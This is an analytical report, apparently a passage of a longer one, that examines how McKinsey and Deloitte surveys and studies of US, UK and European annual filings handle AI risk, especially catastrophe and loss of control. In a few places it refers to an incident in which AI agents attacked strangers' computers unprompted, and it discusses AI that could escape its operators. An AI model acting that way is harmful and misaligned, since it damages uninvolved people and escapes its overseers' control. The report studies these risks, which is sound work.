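In McKinsey's survey, the closest option to loss of control is "unauthorized or unintended action." That could mean an agent that refunds the wrong customer, or a swarm of agents that attacks strangers' computers, as in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Respondents would tick the same box for either, so the survey can't show how many companies are preparing for the more serious kind.

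Human catastrophe is not on the list, but an option such as "loss of human control over AI" would have fit, since McKinsey already asks about national security and political stability, where harms could affect a whole country. The omission can be fairly defended because the question is about what organizations are doing, and McKinsey would learn little from an option that almost nobody could select. But a supermarket chain can't do much about national security or political stability either, and some respondents, such as those at technology companies, might have had something to report about loss of control.

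The list has barely changed since the previous year. Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025), in *The state of AI in 2025*, offered 14 risks, including "unauthorized or unintended action". The only difference is that McKinsey has since split cybersecurity into two options, one for attackers who use AI to exploit technical weaknesses and one for *social engineering*, which means tricking people into giving away access or money. McKinsey now asks in more detail about people who attack with AI, but not in more detail about AI systems that misbehave on their own, although large companies are using many more agents. It does discuss that problem elsewhere. *State of AI trust in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) warns companies about systems "doing the wrong thing" as well as saying it.

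The 2025 report also covered everyday harm in more detail. Singla and colleagues reported in its section on risk that 51 percent of respondents at organizations using AI had seen it cause at least one negative consequence. Nearly a third had seen consequences from inaccuracy, the risk that most organizations, 54 percent, were trying to reduce. Problems with explainability, the ability to say why a system produced a given result, were the second most common, but explainability was not among the risks companies most often worked on. Organizations were managing an average of four AI risks, up from two in 2022.

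Those figures let a manager compare the risks companies were guarding against with what had gone wrong. The 2026 report has no matching figures on harm, so it leaves out useful information about everyday risk as well as existential risk.

### Do companies that manage more risks earn more?

The 2026 chart divides respondents whose organizations use AI into two groups. One consists of 92 respondents McKinsey calls "AI high performers" because they attribute at least 5 percent of their organization's operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant. The other consists of the remaining 1,429.

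High performers report working on more risks than others do. Tinkoff and colleagues found that high performers are much more likely to be dealing with AI-driven attacks on technical weaknesses and with unauthorized or unintended actions, but no more than 56 percent of either group reported working on any one risk on the chart. Tara Balakrishnan, an associate partner at McKinsey, includes risk management among the practices that "sustain deployment" at successful companies. A reader could easily conclude that managing risk makes AI more profitable.

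That may be true, but the survey can't show it, and McKinsey's earlier findings suggest another explanation. In 2025, high performers had put AI to twice as many uses as other companies. They were also more likely to report harm from it, especially over intellectual property and regulatory compliance. Across the whole survey, respondents were more likely to say their organization was working on a risk if that risk had already caused it trouble. A company that uses a lot of AI may therefore earn more from it, suffer more accidents and add more controls, even if the controls do nothing for profit. Alexander Sukharevsky, a senior partner, similarly says in the 2025 report that ambitious companies use AI where mistakes matter more, and manage the risks because they know about them.

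Other differences between the groups could also explain the result. High performers are more than twice as likely to spend over 15 percent of their technology budget on AI, and twice as likely to say their leaders are committed to it. Money and committed leaders could produce both better products and better controls. The same person also reports both the profit and the precautions, and someone proud of a company's AI program might rate both generously.

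McKinsey tried to separate some of these influences in its 2025 report, using a statistical analysis to estimate how much each of 31 variables helped explain which companies were high performers. This method accounts for practices that tend to occur together, such as a large budget and a training program, but it can't show whether a practice came before the profits or after them.

The successful group had only 92 people, which adds uncertainty. If half of a random sample that size give some answer, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92), or 10 percentage points either way. For 1,429 people, it is less than 3 points. So a difference of under 10 points between the groups on any single risk could be chance. The true uncertainty is larger, because McKinsey's respondents were not a random sample and their answers were weighted. The general pattern is probably not chance, though,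 since high performers reported managing more risks in both years.

McKinsey could test the claim a little further with data it already has. The survey had 552 respondents who completed it in both 2025 and 2026, and Tinkoff and colleagues used their answers to check a finding about staff numbers. They could also check whether companies that managed more risks in 2025 earned more from AI a year later. But at the usual rate of 6 percent, only about 33 of the 552 would be high performers. A company could run a better test on itself by introducing new controls in randomly chosen departments first and comparing the results with those in the other departments.

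### Deloitte's shorter list

Deloitte surveyed 3,235 leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025 for its *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026). They ranged from department directors to board members, and half worked in IT. All had some influence over AI at their organization, and every organization already used AI daily. The survey therefore left out anyone whose company had decided against AI, perhaps because of its risks.

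Deloitte asked respondents which AI risks most concerned their organizations. Data privacy and security came first, at 73 percent, followed by legal, intellectual property and regulatory compliance at 50 percent. Governance capabilities and model quality each got 46 percent, and workforce impact got 30 percent. The percentages add up to 245, so respondents chose between two and three answers on average.

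"Other and no concerns" got 0 percent, which after rounding means at most 15 of the 3,199 people who answered the question. More of these leaders may worry about something that wasn't listed. Pew's voters rarely went beyond their list either, and Deloitte asked about the organization's concerns, not the respondent's own. An executive who worries about the future of humanity could still truthfully answer "data privacy".

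From these answers, Deloitte concludes that the risks companies worry about most "all relate to governance". The five options made that conclusion hard to avoid. One was governance itself, which is a way of dealing with harm rather than a kind of harm. Governance teams also normally handle privacy, legal compliance and model quality. Only workforce impact clearly falls outside governance, and it came last. If Deloitte had included physical safety, political stability or loss of control, governance might still have dominated, but the result would have been more informative.

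Deloitte asked separately about the political risk of depending on foreign AI. Sixty-six percent of respondents were at least moderately concerned, and 77 percent said a product's country of origin influences their choice of vendor. So a consultancy can ask executives about dangers far larger than a data leak, at least when the answers could affect what companies buy.

The report puts more emphasis on control when it discusses agents. It says that 23 percent of companies make at least moderate use of them and 74 percent expect to within two years, but only 21 percent have a mature system for governing them. In interviews, some leaders said they had discovered AI models running without formal oversight, and one had found that the company had no clear inventory of its active models. Deloitte advises companies to decide which actions an agent may take without approval, monitor agents in real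 time and record everything they do. This is good advice for keeping control of an AI system, whether the concern is a wrong payment or a much more serious failure.

Another interview, with a former vice president of a telecommunications company, shows why such precautions may not last. The executive expected people to watch agents closely at first, but added, "Maybe someday these things will start to become headless," meaning that agents would run from a dashboard while a smaller staff waited for an alert. Deloitte uses the interview to argue that companies using agents will still need people. It does not discuss the gradual loss of supervision as a risk, although a company could lose the ability to step in this way.

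### How the Big Four write about AI and auditing

Deloitte is one of the *Big Four*, the world's largest accounting networks, along with EY, KPMG and PwC. All four also run large consulting businesses. *Auditing Financial Statements of Clients Using High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hadaoui, 2026), a master's thesis at Kaunas University of Technology in Lithuania, examines what the four firms say about AI in public documents on their auditing work.

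Hadaoui used *directed content analysis*, in which a researcher takes categories from existing theory and then looks for passages that fit them. The sample consisted of 12 documents, three from each firm, with 699 pages in total. Nine were reports on audit quality or on how the firm runs itself, and three were about AI. Hadaoui sorted passages into five themes:

| Theme | Coded passages | Share |
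|---|---|---|
| AI governance and assurance | 5,210 | 60% |
| Use of AI and other technology in auditing | 1,641 | 19% |
| Benefits for audits | 836 | 10% |
| Audit risk | 795 | 9% |
| Professional skepticism | 180 | 2% |

Governance and assurance was the largest theme at every firm, from 49 percent of passages at PwC to 70 percent at EY. *Assurance* means independent checks that a system or a set of accounts is reliable. *Audit risk* here means only the risk that an auditor approves accounts containing a serious error, so its 9 percent share does not measure how much the firms write about the dangers of AI. *Professional skepticism*, the habit of questioning what clients and their systems report, had the smallest share. Hadaoui concludes that the firms present AI mainly as something to govern and control, and give little detail on how auditors should challenge its results.

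Hadaoui is careful about some of the thesis's limits, but the exact percentages deserve little weight. Firms publish transparency reports largely to describe how they govern themselves, and the thesis's codebook treats words such as "board", "committee" and "compliance" as signs of AI governance. The reports average more than 12 coded passages per page, so the count probably includes many that have little to do with AI. Monitoring, validation and human oversight also appear under both audit risk and governance, so a different coder could have put many passages in the other category.

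Oddly, the thesis finds no passages about benefits at EY, KPMG or PwC, although one of KPMG's documents is about using AI in financial reporting and audits. Deloitte supplied more than half of the pages, so it strongly influences the totals. One PwC document is dated 2023 in the sample description but 2021 in the reference list, and the earlier date would put it outside the study period. A single student coded thousands of passages, and the thesis describes no check by a second person.

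The broad finding is still plausible because it matches Deloitte's own conclusion that AI risk is about governance. But the thesis can't show how often the four firms discuss catastrophe, because its codebook has no category for it. Surveys have the same problem when their list of answers leaves a subject out.

### Surveys that ask about catastrophe or the longer term

In June 2023, two weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, CNN reported a poll of 119 chief executives at a Yale University summit. Asked directly whether AI could destroy humanity, 8 percent said it could within five years and 34 percent said within ten. The other 58 percent said it could never happen and they were not worried.

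In answer to another question at the summit, 42 percent said people were overstating the potential catastrophe from AI and 58 percent said they were not. If the same executives answered both questions, at least 16 percent ruled out the destruction of humanity but did not think the talk of catastrophe was exaggerated. They may have had a lesser catastrophe in mind, or may not have thought hard about either question. The wording was also about what AI *could* do, and someone who sees a one in a thousand chance of disaster can agree that it could happen.

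The poll is weak evidence about how dangerous AI is, because its 119 respondents were guests at one event, most had no special knowledge of AI, and their answers are more than three years old. McKinsey's results are another reason to be cautious about executives' forecasts. In 2025, 32 percent of its respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14 percent reported that it had. The Yale poll does show that chief executives will answer a question about extinction and that a large minority did not dismiss the idea, so a consultancy that leaves the subject out cannot assume that its readers have no interest in it.

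The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, asks about a wider range of dangers over a longer period. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, more than a thousand experts from business, government, universities and other organizations rated how severe global risks would be over the next two years and the next ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years but fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. Misinformation and disinformation, which AI can make worse, ranked second over two years and fourth over ten.

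The period a survey asks about therefore matters. McKinsey asks which risks companies are managing now, how many staff they expect to have in a year and how AI will change the business within three years. Deloitte asks about the use of agents in two years and about automation within three. These periods are sensible for planning a budget, but on the Forum's figures, AI ranks near the bottom of the world's problems over two years and near the top over ten.

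The Forum's ranking is also ambiguous. "Adverse outcomes" covers harm to individuals, businesses, ecosystems and economies, so an expert who feared mass unemployment and one who feared extinction could give the same answer. AI can also rise in the ranking because experts expect other dangers to fade. The experts replied in 2025, before the acceleration that Amodei dates to the summer of 2026. If Amodei is right about the pace, some of what they expected in ten years could happen within the period companies already plan for.

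### What consultants call existential

McKinsey's two reports and Deloitte's do not discuss a threat to human survival. Kate Smaje, the senior partner in charge of McKinsey's work on AI, used the word "existential" about consulting when she told the Wall Street Journal that AI is "existential for our profession". Landymore, in *McKinsey Terrified as It Realizes AI Can Do Its Job Perfectly*, also quotes her next remark: "I think it’s an existential good for us."

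The Journal's article of August 2, 2025, excerpted on the investment blog climateerinvest as *AI Is Coming for the Consultants. Inside McKinsey, 'This Is Existential.'* (2025), explains the threat. Clients pay McKinsey a great deal to gather information, analyze it and present the results, and AI can increasingly do all three in seconds. Smaje's answer makes sense if McKinsey can use AI to do better work or sell advice about it. The phrase makes sense only if "existential" has its business meaning.

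In their surveys, the consultancies also press clients to move fast. Most of Deloitte's respondents expect to need more than a year to solve the main problems with their most important AI projects, which Deloitte calls "far too long" in such a competitive market. The same report finds that agents are spreading faster than the means to govern them. In McKinsey's 2025 report, Sukharevsky notes that the companies profiting most from AI also report more harm from it, then advises struggling companies to "pursue a bold agenda".

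## What content analyses of company reports find

Companies write their own lists of risks in their annual reports, whereas executives who answer a consultancy's survey choose from a list written by someone else. Regulators and investors can also sue a company over errors or omissions in its report. Researchers have sorted tens of thousands of these reports, by hand and by machine, and found that warnings about AI have multiplied since 2022 but mostly contain little detail. Most of the researchers didn't look for warnings about a catastrophe for humanity, so it is harder to tell whether the reports contain any.

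### Why an annual report differs from marketing

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) compared two standard sections of the 10-K. The Business section describes what the company makes and sells, and the Risk Factors section contains its warnings to investors. A false or incomplete filing can lead to lawsuits, SEC action or even criminal charges. In the 2024 fiscal year, the SEC brought 583 enforcement actions on all subjects, with $8.2 billion in financial remedies.

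The SEC has no rules specifically about AI, so companies apply the general test of materiality, according to *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026), an article in a law firm's newsletter, The Pomerantz Monitor. But the SEC has fined companies for *AI-washing*, or exaggerating what their AI can do, and shareholders have sued companies for warning too little about the risks of using it. Companies therefore have reason to make more modest claims about their AI and to disclose more of its risks.

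In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 similarly requires a company's annual report to describe its principal risks and uncertainties. Under non-binding guidance, these risks should be specific to the company rather than generic, as Jaworski and Sutton (2026) explain in *The AI Risk Observatory*.

These duties serve investors rather than the public. A company has to report that its AI system could harm strangers only if that harm could also hurt the company, for example through a fine, a lawsuit or lost customers. The threat of liability does not guarantee clear writing either. The SEC tried to shorten risk sections in 2020, but they have kept growing, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (2024).

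### Thirty thousand American filings

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected the 10-Ks that US public companies filed for 2020 through 2024, more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies. A program searched them for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "chatbot" and "AGI", and extracted the sentences containing them. It found about 110,000 matches in 50,700 different sentences.

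The researchers read a random sample of 385 matches to check how many were really about AI. Of these, 383 were, which gives a *precision* of 99.5 percent. They estimated with 95 percent confidence that the precision across all matches was at least 98.78 percent. They did not measure *recall*, the share of all passages about AI that the search found. The search would have missed a company that wrote only about "automated decision tools", so the counts are probably a little low.

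The share of companies that mentioned AI in their Risk Factors rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024. The share that mentioned it in the Business section rose less, from 12 percent to nearly 25 percent. By 2024, 26 percent of all companies mentioned AI as a risk without mentioning it as part of their business, and only 7 percent did the reverse. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that the SEC's campaign against AI-washing, which punishes companies for overstating their use of AI, may explain some of this.

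The 43 percent includes every company with an AI keyword in the right section, whether or not it describes a risk. When the researchers read 495 of the extracted sentences, they discarded 51, about one in ten, because these were headings or vague remarks such as "we use AI". Some companies may have been counted only because of such sentences, but an error of that size could not account for a tenfold increase.

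### What 50 companies warn about

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues studied 50 companies' filings for 2024 to find out what the warnings were about. They chose 20 companies at random, the ten largest US technology companies, and 20 more that had mentioned AI in their Risk Factors for the first time that year but not in their Business section. After some sentences were discarded, two researchers independently labeled the remaining 444, and a sentence could have several labels.

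The researchers used four broad categories of risk. *Legal* risk covers regulation, lawsuits and intellectual property. *Competitive* risk covers rapid change and the cost of keeping up. *Reputational* risk is damage to the company's name. *Societal* risk covers everything else. The researchers divided this last category further, using a taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that lists 24 kinds of danger from AI.

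The two coders agreed on 82 to 95.5 percent of sentences, depending on the category. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, so the researchers also calculated *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they agreed perfectly. For competitive risk, they agreed on 82 percent of sentences and kappa was 0.60, which implies that chance would have produced about 55 percent agreement: (0.82 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55) = 0.60. Kappa was 0.75 for reputational risk, 0.80 for legal risk and 0.82 for societal risk. The figures for competitive risk are therefore the least certain, though still usable.

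Legal risk got the most space, averaging 11 sentences per filing, followed by competitive risk with 8, societal risk with 5 and reputational risk with 2. These averages probably leave out companies that never mentioned the category, since 11 legal sentences from each of 50 companies would make 550 sentences, more than the whole sample contains.

Many of the competitive warnings are about using too little AI. Companies told investors that they might fall behind in innovation, lose customers to AI-based rivals or fail to adopt AI fast enough. These warnings count as disclosures of AI risk, but the natural response to them is to adopt AI faster. A rise in the number of AI risk disclosures is therefore not evidence that companies are becoming more cautious about AI.

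Among societal risks, attacks by outsiders were the most common. Twenty-seven of the 50 companies had at least one sentence in the category of cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. The MIT taxonomy puts phishing emails and biological weapons in this same category, so a company can be counted without mentioning mass harm. The researchers' example, from the energy technology company Baker Hughes, is about hackers who use AI to attack more often and with better tools.

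The sample had no sentences about dangerous AI capabilities or about *multi-agent risks*, which arise when AI systems interact. The researchers' breakdown also has no entry for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human values, the danger in Bostrom's paper-clip example. Environmental damage and job losses were missing too.

Fifty companies are too few to show that no company in the United States gives such warnings. If 6 percent of similar companies mentioned dangerous capabilities, a random sample of 50 would include none of them about 5 percent of the time (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). Six percent of the roughly 3,000 companies that mentioned AI in their Risk Factors for 2024 would be about 180. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders have spoken most about catastrophe, were also private at the time and filed no 10-Ks.

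Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the large technology companies in their sample tended to attribute societal harm to third parties, such as suppliers of faulty data or customers who misuse a model, and rarely acknowledged their own part in developing and deploying the technology. Meta, for example, warned that it might lack "insight into, or control over" what third parties do with AI. This may well be true, and a lawyer would want it disclosed to investors. But in a loss of control, the developer's own system would cause the harm, and a company that habitually attributes harm to others has no obvious place to mention that danger.

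Some other companies were more candid. An infrastructure fund run by Blackstone told investors that neither it nor the companies it owns could "fully validate" how AI turns inputs into outputs. Cognizant, which sells technology services, warned that testing AI for security, accuracy and bias takes significant investment and could reduce its profits. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found boilerplate in all three groups of companies but did not measure how common it was.

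### Ten thousand British reports

Jaworski and Sutton measured it, using a language model to code the reports. Their study, funded by the UK's AI Security Institute and published in October 2026, covers 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 British companies listed in London. The reports date from 2020 to 2025, plus 339 from the first months of 2026.

A keyword search first picked out 24,189 passages that mentioned AI, together with the two paragraphs on either side. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then processed them in two stages. The first stage classified each passage by the kind of mention: use of AI by the company, a risk from AI, a named supplier, a harm that had already happened, something vaguer, or a false match. A passage counted as a risk only if it attributed the danger to AI. Under the model's instructions, "We use AI and face growing cyber threats" did not qualify, because it did not connect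 the threats to AI.

In the second stage, the model assigned each passage about risk to one or more of ten categories. It also graded how directly the passage attributed the risk to AI and how substantive the warning was.

The researchers tested the first stage on 474 passages that a person had labeled. The model found 97 percent of the passages about risk, but 18 percent of the passages it labeled as risk were about something else, so it overcounted somewhat. All the test passages came from large companies' reports from 2023 and 2024, so the model's accuracy on small companies or earlier years is unknown.

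| Year of publication | Reports that mention AI as a risk | Reports with mostly substantive warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 2022 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 2023 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 41.2% | 4.3% |

Most American filings for 2024 appeared in early 2025, so the 43 percent in the US study and the 41.2 percent in the British one cover much the same period. Different methods in two countries produced nearly the same figure, which makes both more believable. If the British count includes only passages that explicitly name AI as the cause of a risk, the 2025 figure falls to 30.3 percent, but the rise over time is just as clear. The share was 66.4 percent among the early reports for 2026, though companies that report early may not be typical.

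### From boilerplate to substance

Sample sentences in Jaworski and Sutton's instructions to the model illustrate the three grades of substance. A bank's statement that AI poses risks to its business, which it continues to monitor, would be *boilerplate*, since any company could print it unchanged. A statement that the bank's AI models may produce unreliable outputs that could affect credit decisions would be *moderate*, because it describes what could go wrong but not what the bank is doing about it. If the bank added that a person must review every AI decision involving more than £50,000, the statement would be *substantive*, because it would describe both a specific danger and a concrete response.

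In 2025, 643 reports mentioned AI as a risk. Jaworski and Sutton graded 67 of them (10.4 percent) as substantive, 78.5 percent as moderate and 11 percent as boilerplate. Most companies therefore say what kind of risk they face, so the usual complaint that AI warnings are pure boilerplate is too harsh. But most don't say how they are responding to the risk.

The 4.3 percent in the table is the share of reports graded substantive overall. Each report received the grade given to most of its risk passages, with ties going to the higher grade. A report with three moderate passages and two substantive ones would therefore count as moderate, although an investor could learn a good deal from the two substantive ones. The share of reports with at least one substantive warning must be at least 4.3 percent and could be considerably higher.

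The grades also measure how detailed a warning is, not how important the risk is. A warning about a minor billing error could be graded substantive if it named a control and a deadline. A warning about human extinction would almost certainly be graded moderate at best, because few companies could name anything they were doing to prevent it.

The reports hardly mentioned harms that had already happened. The model tagged nine passages, in seven of the 9,821 reports, but when the researchers read them, only five, in four reports, described real incidents caused by AI. Yet in McKinsey's 2025 survey, about half of respondents at organizations using AI said it had caused at least one negative consequence. The two groups of companies are different, and the model may have missed some incidents, since the passages used to test it included no real ones. But the gap is so wide that companies very likely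 experience many AI failures they leave out of their annual reports, probably because most are too small to matter to investors.

### Ten categories, none of them catastrophe

Competitive risk was the most common category in the British reports for 2025, appearing in 27.4 percent of them. Cybersecurity followed at 25.7 percent, then operational failures at 24.2 percent and regulation at 20.5 percent. The other six categories were reputation and ethics, dependence on suppliers, misinformation, effects on workers, the environment, and national security, which was the least common at 2.7 percent.

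None of the ten categories is for catastrophe or loss of human control. If a company had warned that an AI system might escape its operators, the model could have classified the warning under operational failures or national security, or under no category at all. In each case the warning would have been counted with mostly other things, so the totals would not show it separately.

Jaworski and Sutton tested whether their list of risk categories had left anything out. They gave the model 100 passages about risk and told it to invent its own labels. It labelled 96 of them, producing 107 labels, many of them near-duplicates such as two names for AI fraud. The researchers merged these by hand into eight themes and found no sign of a missing category. This is some evidence that the codebook had not hidden frequent mentions of catastrophe.

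The check is weak evidence about uncommon subjects, though. The 96 passages came from the same small set of large companies that the researchers had used to test the model. Four of the study's own categories never emerged as themes, including operational failures, which the model found in almost a quarter of the 2025 reports. Since the check missed a subject that common, it could easily miss a rare warning about loss of control.

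The ten risk categories are also less reliable than the simple count of risk mentions. The researchers compared the model's labels with a person's using the *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of labels both assigned divided by the number either assigned. If the person labels a passage "cybersecurity" and the model labels it "cybersecurity", "regulation" and "reputation", they share one label out of three, for a score of 0.33. The average score was also 0.33 for the ten risk categories, compared with 0.73 for the broader labels (risk, use, supplier and so on).

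Much of the disagreement came from the model assigning more labels than the person did, and the researchers thought many of the extra labels were valid. But there was only one annotator, so nobody knows how well two people would have agreed. The researchers also rechecked each disagreement with the model before setting the final labels, which may have pulled the human answers towards the model's. With an overlap of only a third, the small gap between cybersecurity and operational failures means very little, and the figure for a rare category such as national security could be quite wrong.

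### The largest companies in the United States and Europe

Business journalists most often quote figures from The Conference Board, a business research organization. It counts how many companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of the largest US companies, mention AI in their Risk Factors, as Morrison (2025) explains in *S&P 500 AI-Related Risk Factor Disclosure*. In October 2025, The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) put the share at 72 percent, up from 12 percent in 2023. The share was 58 percent in 2024, according to Vien (2025) in *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a ‘material risk’*. Deloitte and the University of Southern California separately reviewed S&P 500 filings and found a similar share for 2024, just over 60 percent.

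In April 2026, The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) gave a figure of 83 percent. The earlier figure of 72 percent was also for 2025, so the difference of about 55 companies doesn't represent another year's growth. The earlier count stopped at August 15, while the later one used data as of December. Companies whose financial year ends in the summer or early fall file their 10-Ks after mid-August, so the first count probably missed their newest warnings. The Board didn't explain the revision in its release, and a change in how it classified the filings could also have contributed.

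These shares are much higher than the 43 percent for all US public companies, partly because large companies have more lawyers, more uses for AI and more investors watching them. The Board also defines AI broadly. Vien notes that the definition includes robotics and automation as well as language models.

The Board and the academic study of US filings examined similar filings but ranked the risks quite differently. In the Board's analysis, reputation came first, cited by 38 percent of companies, and cybersecurity second, at 20 percent. In the academic study, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that reputation got the least space of their four categories. Much of the difference comes from how the two studies label risks. The Board counts a failed AI project, a chatbot's mistake or a privacy breach as a reputational risk if the company says it could damage its name, whereas the academic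 study has separate categories for inaccurate systems and privacy. The Board also counts companies, while the academic study counts sentences.

Cybersecurity is the risk mentioned most by companies in the S&P Europe 350, an index of large European companies, according to The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026). As in the United States, disclosure has risen steeply since 2023, and banks and other financial companies account for much of the increase. The Board thinks regulation matters more in Europe. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide revenue for some violations, so investors have a financial interest in how companies document and oversee AI. The Board says American companies are responding more to the spread of AI through their own operations and to expected scrutiny. Both groups emphasize reputation, cybersecurity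 and regulation.

### Disclosure as a way to look responsible

Companies may also write about AI risk to show that they are behaving properly. Sage (2025) tests this idea in *Constructing Legitimacy Through AI Disclosure*, a master's thesis at the University of Oregon. The thesis uses *legitimacy theory*, which holds that organizations try to appear in line with society's norms because they depend on public acceptance. If the theory is right, companies under more scrutiny should write more about AI and stress its risks and regulation.

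Sage studied 100 filings for 2024, about two-thirds from US companies, spread across 11 industries. Sage classed technology, media, health care, finance and non-essential consumer goods (such as cars) as high-pressure industries, and industries such as energy, materials, utilities and everyday consumer goods as low-pressure. Sage then assigned each passage about AI to one of seven themes. Two coders tested the method on 11 of the filings and agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.89.

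Companies under high pressure wrote an average of 2,071 words about AI, compared with 493 for the rest. This fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that technology and media companies make and use more AI, so they have more to write about. Because Sage assigned pressure by industry, the thesis can't separate the two explanations.

Sage also concludes that companies under high pressure put more emphasis on risk, since 63 percent of all passages about risk came from them. But those companies wrote 73 percent of all the passages. As a share of what each group wrote, the result is the opposite:

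| Theme | High-pressure companies | Low-pressure companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 130 of 574 passages (23%) | 76 of 208 passages (37%) |
| Regulation | 121 of 574 (21%) | 22 of 208 (11%) |
| Opportunities | 182 of 574 (32%) | 54 of 208 (26%) |

The claim about regulation holds up, but the claim about risk does not. Companies under scrutiny devoted proportionally more space to rules and opportunities, while the others were more likely to mention AI only as a danger. This pattern is still compatible with companies seeking approval, though in a more upbeat way than Sage describes.

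In Sage's thesis, passages about reducing risk make up 1.3 percent of the words about AI, compared with 36.4 percent for passages about risk itself. This agrees with Jaworski and Sutton's finding that companies name dangers without explaining what they do about them. The exact figure of 1.3 percent is doubtful, because one table in the thesis lists 67 passages about reducing risk and another lists 11. The sample included only companies that mentioned AI, so the thesis provides no evidence about companies that didn't.

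### What silence can mean

No study of annual filings discussed here reports a company warning that AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity. Companies may deny the danger, consider it immaterial, avoid mentioning it on legal advice, or describe it in words that the researchers had no category for. Some of the studies' codebooks could capture such warnings better than others.

| Study | Where a warning of catastrophe would go | Result |
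|---|---|---|
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | Dangerous capabilities, conflicting goals or multi-agent risks | None in 50 companies |
| Jaworski and Sutton | Operational failures, national security or nowhere | No separate count |
| The Conference Board, Europe | "Adverse consequences and other" | No separate count |
| Sage | The general theme of risk | No separate count |

The lack of a suitable category therefore explains why three of the four studies report no warnings of catastrophe. The coders of the US sample did have suitable categories and found nothing that fit, so such warnings are probably rare in filings rather than just overlooked by researchers.

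Most companies probably leave extinction out of their reports because it isn't material. The law requires them to disclose what could harm the company or its investors, and British guidance calls for risks specific to the company. Extinction isn't specific to any company. It would make all shares worthless at once, so knowing about the risk doesn't help an investor choose between a supermarket and an airline.

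Companies treat some nearer dangers the same way. In The Conference Board's 2026 release, 75 percent of 130 executives, mostly at US public companies, said AI would disrupt employment on a large scale within three years. The US sample, from the year before, had no disclosures about AI displacing workers. Evidently, executives can expect job losses and still leave them out of their companies' disclosures. Mass unemployment mainly harms people other than the shareholders, at least at first.

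Companies that develop powerful AI or depend heavily on it have a weaker case for treating catastrophic AI risk as immaterial. A disaster far short of extinction could bring them lawsuits, emergency regulation or a ban on their main product, all of which would matter to investors. An AI system that attacked strangers' computers without being told to, as in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, would be a material event for many developers even if nobody died.

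Legal caution can lead companies either to add warnings or to withhold details. The National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls drafting risk factors "inherently defensive", and a defensive lawyer would normally rather add a warning than omit one. That makes silence about catastrophe somewhat surprising. But Jaworski and Sutton point out that being specific about AI risks may create liability or alarm investors. A company that described in detail how its model might escape control would give future plaintiffs evidence that it knew of the danger. This caution explains vague warnings better than missing ones, because a company could protect itself with a single general sentence about catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

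The British data also suggest that whether a company reports AI as a risk depends heavily on the rules it reports under. Companies on AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller firms, must describe their main risks but are exempt from the stricter governance code that applies to companies on the main market. In 2025, 30.4 percent of AIM reports mentioned using AI and only 6.4 percent mentioned it as a risk. On the main market, the figures were 55.6 and 57.8 percent. AIM companies are smaller, which must explain part of the gap, but AI is unlikely to be that much safer for them.

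Denial is the least supported explanation for what company filings leave out about AI risk. A filing records what a company's lawyers chose to tell investors, not what its executives believe. At the Yale summit in June 2023, 42 percent of chief executives said AI could destroy humanity within ten years. That year, only 12 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed any AI risk. The two groups overlap only partly, if at all, but the figures make it unsafe to infer what executives believe from what a filing omits.

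Companies can also start reporting AI risks quickly. The share of British reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from less than 5 percent in 2022 to 41 percent three years later. Earlier research on climate change and cybersecurity, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues review, found that companies often reported too little until regulators demanded more. Apart from a few hundred early British reports, all the filings in these studies date from before 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei describes and the incidents with AI agents that followed.

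Researchers could narrow down the explanations for this silence without waiting for new filings. Jaworski and Sutton have released all 24,189 of their passages, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues have published their search tool. Researchers could search for phrases such as "loss of control", "catastrophic" or "superintelligence", read the results, and compare companies that build advanced AI with those that only buy it. If companies are silent mainly because the risk is immaterial to them, the builders should mention catastrophe more often than the buyers, as Anthropic does in its prospectus.

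## When an AI company warns its own investors of catastrophe

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it made public on October 26, warns prospective investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Researchers had not reported finding such a warning in any annual filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the prospectus's risk factors the wildest in the history of initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies first sell shares to the public.

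In its September 10 column *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), Semafor's business desk called "we might cause the end of civilization" a "doozy of a risk factor" and jokingly drafted its own version. Less than three weeks later, Reuters reported on the real wording, which it had seen in a draft of Anthropic's prospectus. The report, published by The Straits Times as *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), noted that few companies, if any, had ever suggested to investors that their technology could cause human extinction.

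### How much of the filing is about risk

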